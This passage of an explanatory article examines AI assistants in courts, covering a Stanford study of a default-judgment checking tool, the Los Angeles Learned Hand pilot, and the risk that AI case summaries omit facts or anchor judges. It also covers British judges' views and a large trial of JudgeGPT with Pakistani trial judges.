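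The researchers used 200 cases filed in 2023 and 2024 by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders. They used 20 cases to develop the assistant and 180 to test it. Law students working as research assistants labelled every case three times, and the majority answer counted as correct. The labels are not perfect, since the students' answers about the date of the last payment agreed only 85% of the time.

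The experiment used 66 other law students, not judges or court staff. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. The table shows how often each group was right on the seven legal checks and how many real defects it caught. The defect counts were calculated from the published rates.

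| Legal check | Right, unassisted | Right, assisted | Defects caught, unassisted | Defects caught, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of last payment, and a lawsuit within four years of it | 78% | 88% | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Evidence of the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Evidence of the debtor's last known address | 86% | 91% | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
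| Evidence of every later owner of the debt | 87% | 92% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| A document showing that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| A sworn declaration from someone who knows the records | 96% | 99% | – | – |
| A request for no more than the original complaint asked for | 90% | 90% | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Worledge and colleagues report that, in relative terms, assisted students were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points, from about 88% to 93%, and the time for each check fell by 12.6 seconds, from about 49 seconds to 36. Over seven checks, that saves about a minute and a half per case.

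Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. When checking the date of the last payment, unassisted students wrongly found a defect about 44 times in 182 reviews, compared with about 24 times for assisted students. Across all rows except the bottom one, the assisted group caught 69 of 86 real defects and the unassisted group caught 70. In the bottom row, assisted students were much better at catching defects, but the study counted any check a student didn't finish in time as satisfied, so some of the misses may only reflect students running out of time.

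Unlike the students, who were quick to reject claims, the court rejects too few. In a sample of 100 requests for default judgment, it had rejected none on these grounds, although the researchers found six that should have failed outright. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students' readiness to reject claims may have hidden a benefit that busy staff would get. That could be true, but it needs to be tested with staff, and the researchers are planning a year-long study in the court.

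The students with the assistant also matched or beat the assistant alone on six of the seven checks, by up to about two percentage points. This is a modest sign that the students and the assistant complement each other, in a task where the answer is usually stated in the text. On the seventh check, which compared the request with the complaint, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time and the students who used it were right 90% of the time.

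None of this helps a debtor who paid last year but never told the court. The file contains almost nothing except the company's papers, and a language model can be too easily swayed by the only argument it receives. Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University tested how easily lawyers' arguments sway AI judges. Suttle says in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* that those arguments substantially shape the models' legal conclusions. In the Stanford design, the model checks whether a particular document exists rather than deciding who should win, which limits this danger.

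### The Los Angeles pilot

In February 2026, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing a broader assistant called Learned Hand, after the American judge. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that six civil judges and their research attorneys have access under a contract worth about $314,000. The product combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

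A judge uploads the filings, and the software organizes the record, researches the law and analyses the arguments. It can also draft a tentative ruling. According to Learned Hand's announcement of the pilot, every output links to its source in the case file. Court officials say in the Los Angeles Times article *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) that judges must "review and edit the draft" before adopting it. A judge can therefore check quotations, correct the draft or discard it.

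Accounts of how judges are using it conflict. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that the judges and attorneys mainly use it for research, summaries and help with drafting tentative rulings. In Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026), Lawrence Riff, who supervises the civil judges, denied in June that they were using generative AI to draft orders. A court spokesperson says the tests use motions that judges have already decided. Slayton and Riff could both be right if the drafts are exercises that no judge issues. But the contract also allows use in live cases, and the court would not say whether the people involved in test cases know about the testing. The court's policy requires disclosure only when AI has written an entire document.

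The court does not use the software in criminal cases, but the contract would allow it for motions to suppress evidence and challenges to a conviction. Officials would not describe in detail what the software must achieve before the court expands its use. A spokesperson said the court holds the software to the standards for law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research and neutral writing. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported in May.

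### What an accurate summary can leave out

A judge reading a case file makes many small choices, such as which document to open first and which facts to follow up. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, calls these "micro-judgments". She thinks hiding them inside an AI assistant's polished answer is far more dangerous than the invented citations that get most of the attention.

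Suppose Ellis's file is 40 pages long and his hospital letter is on page 31. The summary reads "missed one hearing eight months ago; warrant issued", with a link to the warrant. The judge clicks the link and finds that the statement is correct, but nothing on the screen leads to the letter.

Links let a judge check how much of the summary the file supports, but they don't show how much important material the summary leaves out. To find that out, the judge would have to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

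An assistant can miss a fact because its search never retrieved the page, though Worledge and colleagues say this was rare in the cases they used for development. Its instructions can also lead it to leave facts out. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) warns that summaries tailored to one side's role in a case may omit facts or arguments that favour the other side. If the prosecutor's office prepares the summary that everybody uses, the letter on page 31 is at particular risk of being left out.

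A model may also respond differently from a judge to facts that arouse sympathy. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal and varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant. The portrayal influenced professional judges in the same experiment but not the model, even when prompts asked it to behave more like a human judge. Whether sympathy should matter here is debatable. The experiment tested an older model's verdicts, not summaries, but it gives courts a reason to check whether their software's summaries leave out facts that judges would use.

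A fixed list of questions, as in the Default Assistant, makes some omissions visible, because a missing contract appears as "Not Satisfied". The list would reveal Ellis's letter only if it included a question about excuses. Highlighting passages in the original document leaves the surrounding text in view, so a reader can still come across something unexpected. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights and summaries with 206 law students, but it examined how efficiently they worked rather than what they overlooked.

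Human assistants leave things out too. Dominguez Braswell admits that she couldn't reconstruct every choice behind a memo from her own law clerk. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, distinguishes human assistants from software because a judge can train a research attorney, learn how far to trust her, and ignore her work when it is poor, all of which he did. He also worries about a single error spreading through an entire court. An attorney who habitually skips medical letters harms the defendants in one courtroom, but software that did the same would affect every judge who used it.

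### What British judges would delegate

Twelve British judges discussed these risks in focus groups in 2025. Five sat on the UK Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in a county court. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen found in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* that the judges were open to AI help with most kinds of work, but not with fact-finding in trial courts. One judge said that nobody could rely on AI to set out the facts when they may depend on who is telling the truth. The judges were more willing to let AI set out the facts on appeal, where an earlier court has already settled them and writing them out again is tedious.

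That line leaves most of a bail hearing to humans. Nobody has yet settled whether Ellis's excuse is true. If software writes "was in hospital" instead of "says he was in hospital", it makes a finding of fact without anyone noticing.

The judges also valued browsing. One feared that, as AI spread, "humans never go into the source documents", and so never come across the document that doesn't fit. But another said that a judge searching a file may already have an answer in mind and notice only what supports it, whereas the software isn't given the answer the judge expects. That would be an advantage only if the judge's question didn't reveal the expected answer.

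Some judges wanted more than a summary. One was certain they would save a tenth of their working time if AI could read the paperwork and supply "a short summary and suggestion of what the right answer is". But judges who had tried existing products were often disappointed. One had used Microsoft's Copilot on a group of documents and would not trust it to summarize unfamiliar material, where a summary would be most useful.

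Twelve mostly senior judges in hour-long discussions can't represent a judiciary, and most of them hear few cases like Ellis's. A survey of US federal judges found that 60% used AI at least occasionally in their work and 22% used it daily or weekly. PYMNTS reported that the survey covered 112 judges. Another 38% had never used AI, according to The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows*.

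### Drafts and first impressions

A draft ruling raises a further concern because it gives the judge a conclusion as well as a selection of facts. Los Angeles County's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, told the Los Angeles Times that even a human clerk's tentative view greatly influences a judge who has not yet formed one. An anonymous judge in the same court said that a draft becomes the judge's reference point even if the judge doesn't adopt it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

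There is evidence that judges are susceptible to anchoring. Dominguez Braswell cites an experiment with 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and the framing of a question affected decisions, and a later study in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. Neither study involved a draft written by software. The lay participants described earlier did not anchor on a risk score, but they saw a single number rather than several pages of argument, so their results may not carry over to drafts.

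*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial of a language model with working judges. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and the third got the course alone. Specific training quadrupled use of the assistant and moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and toward tasks such as improving or summarizing text. The trial did not measure anchoring directly.

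In a district where the median share of judges had both the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments did not seem to suffer. These results are encouraging for courts with long backlogs. But an omitted fact comes to light on appeal only if a party notices the omission and can afford to appeal, and a well-written judgment can rest on an incomplete summary.

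No published experiment appears to have given judges or clerks a summary with an important fact missing and counted how many noticed. A court could run one on closed cases, so that nobody's liberty would be at stake. It would give some judges the file alone, others the file with a complete summary, and others the file with a summary that left out the hospital letter. To test anchoring, it could give half the judges a draft that refused release and the others a draft that granted it, then compare their decisions.

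Some judges already choose when in a case to use AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the American survey, told the Washington Post's Wu (2026) that he has software build a timeline before a hearing. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling, but only after he has decided, so the draft can't suggest the outcome. The timeline may still have shaped it.

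Dominguez Braswell would build pauses into the software. Before offering any analysis, the software would ask the judge to frame the issue, then show that framing beside the two sides' versions. If the judge's wording closely followed one side's brief, the judge could ask whether that side had set the terms. The software would also record the judge's tentative view after a first reading and show it again at the end. At another pause, it would list facts the judge seemed to assume and show whether the record supported them.

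She acknowledges that writing down a first impression might harden it. The software could also be wrong about what the judge is thinking, so she wants it to ask questions rather than announce conclusions. Stored first impressions would reveal how a judge deliberates, and she thinks they need the same protection as private notes. The county that wants to measure what its judges add would want those same records, and it would have to agree with the judges on what it could keep. The pauses also take time, which is a bigger problem in a five-minute bail hearing than in a civil lawsuit, and nobody has yet shown that they improve decisions.

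A check on assumptions could still help when a fact isn't in the file. If the judge wrote that Ellis had ignored his last court date, the software could flag that the record contains a warrant but no reason for the absence. The judge would then have a reason to ask Ellis's lawyer, who has the letter in her bag.
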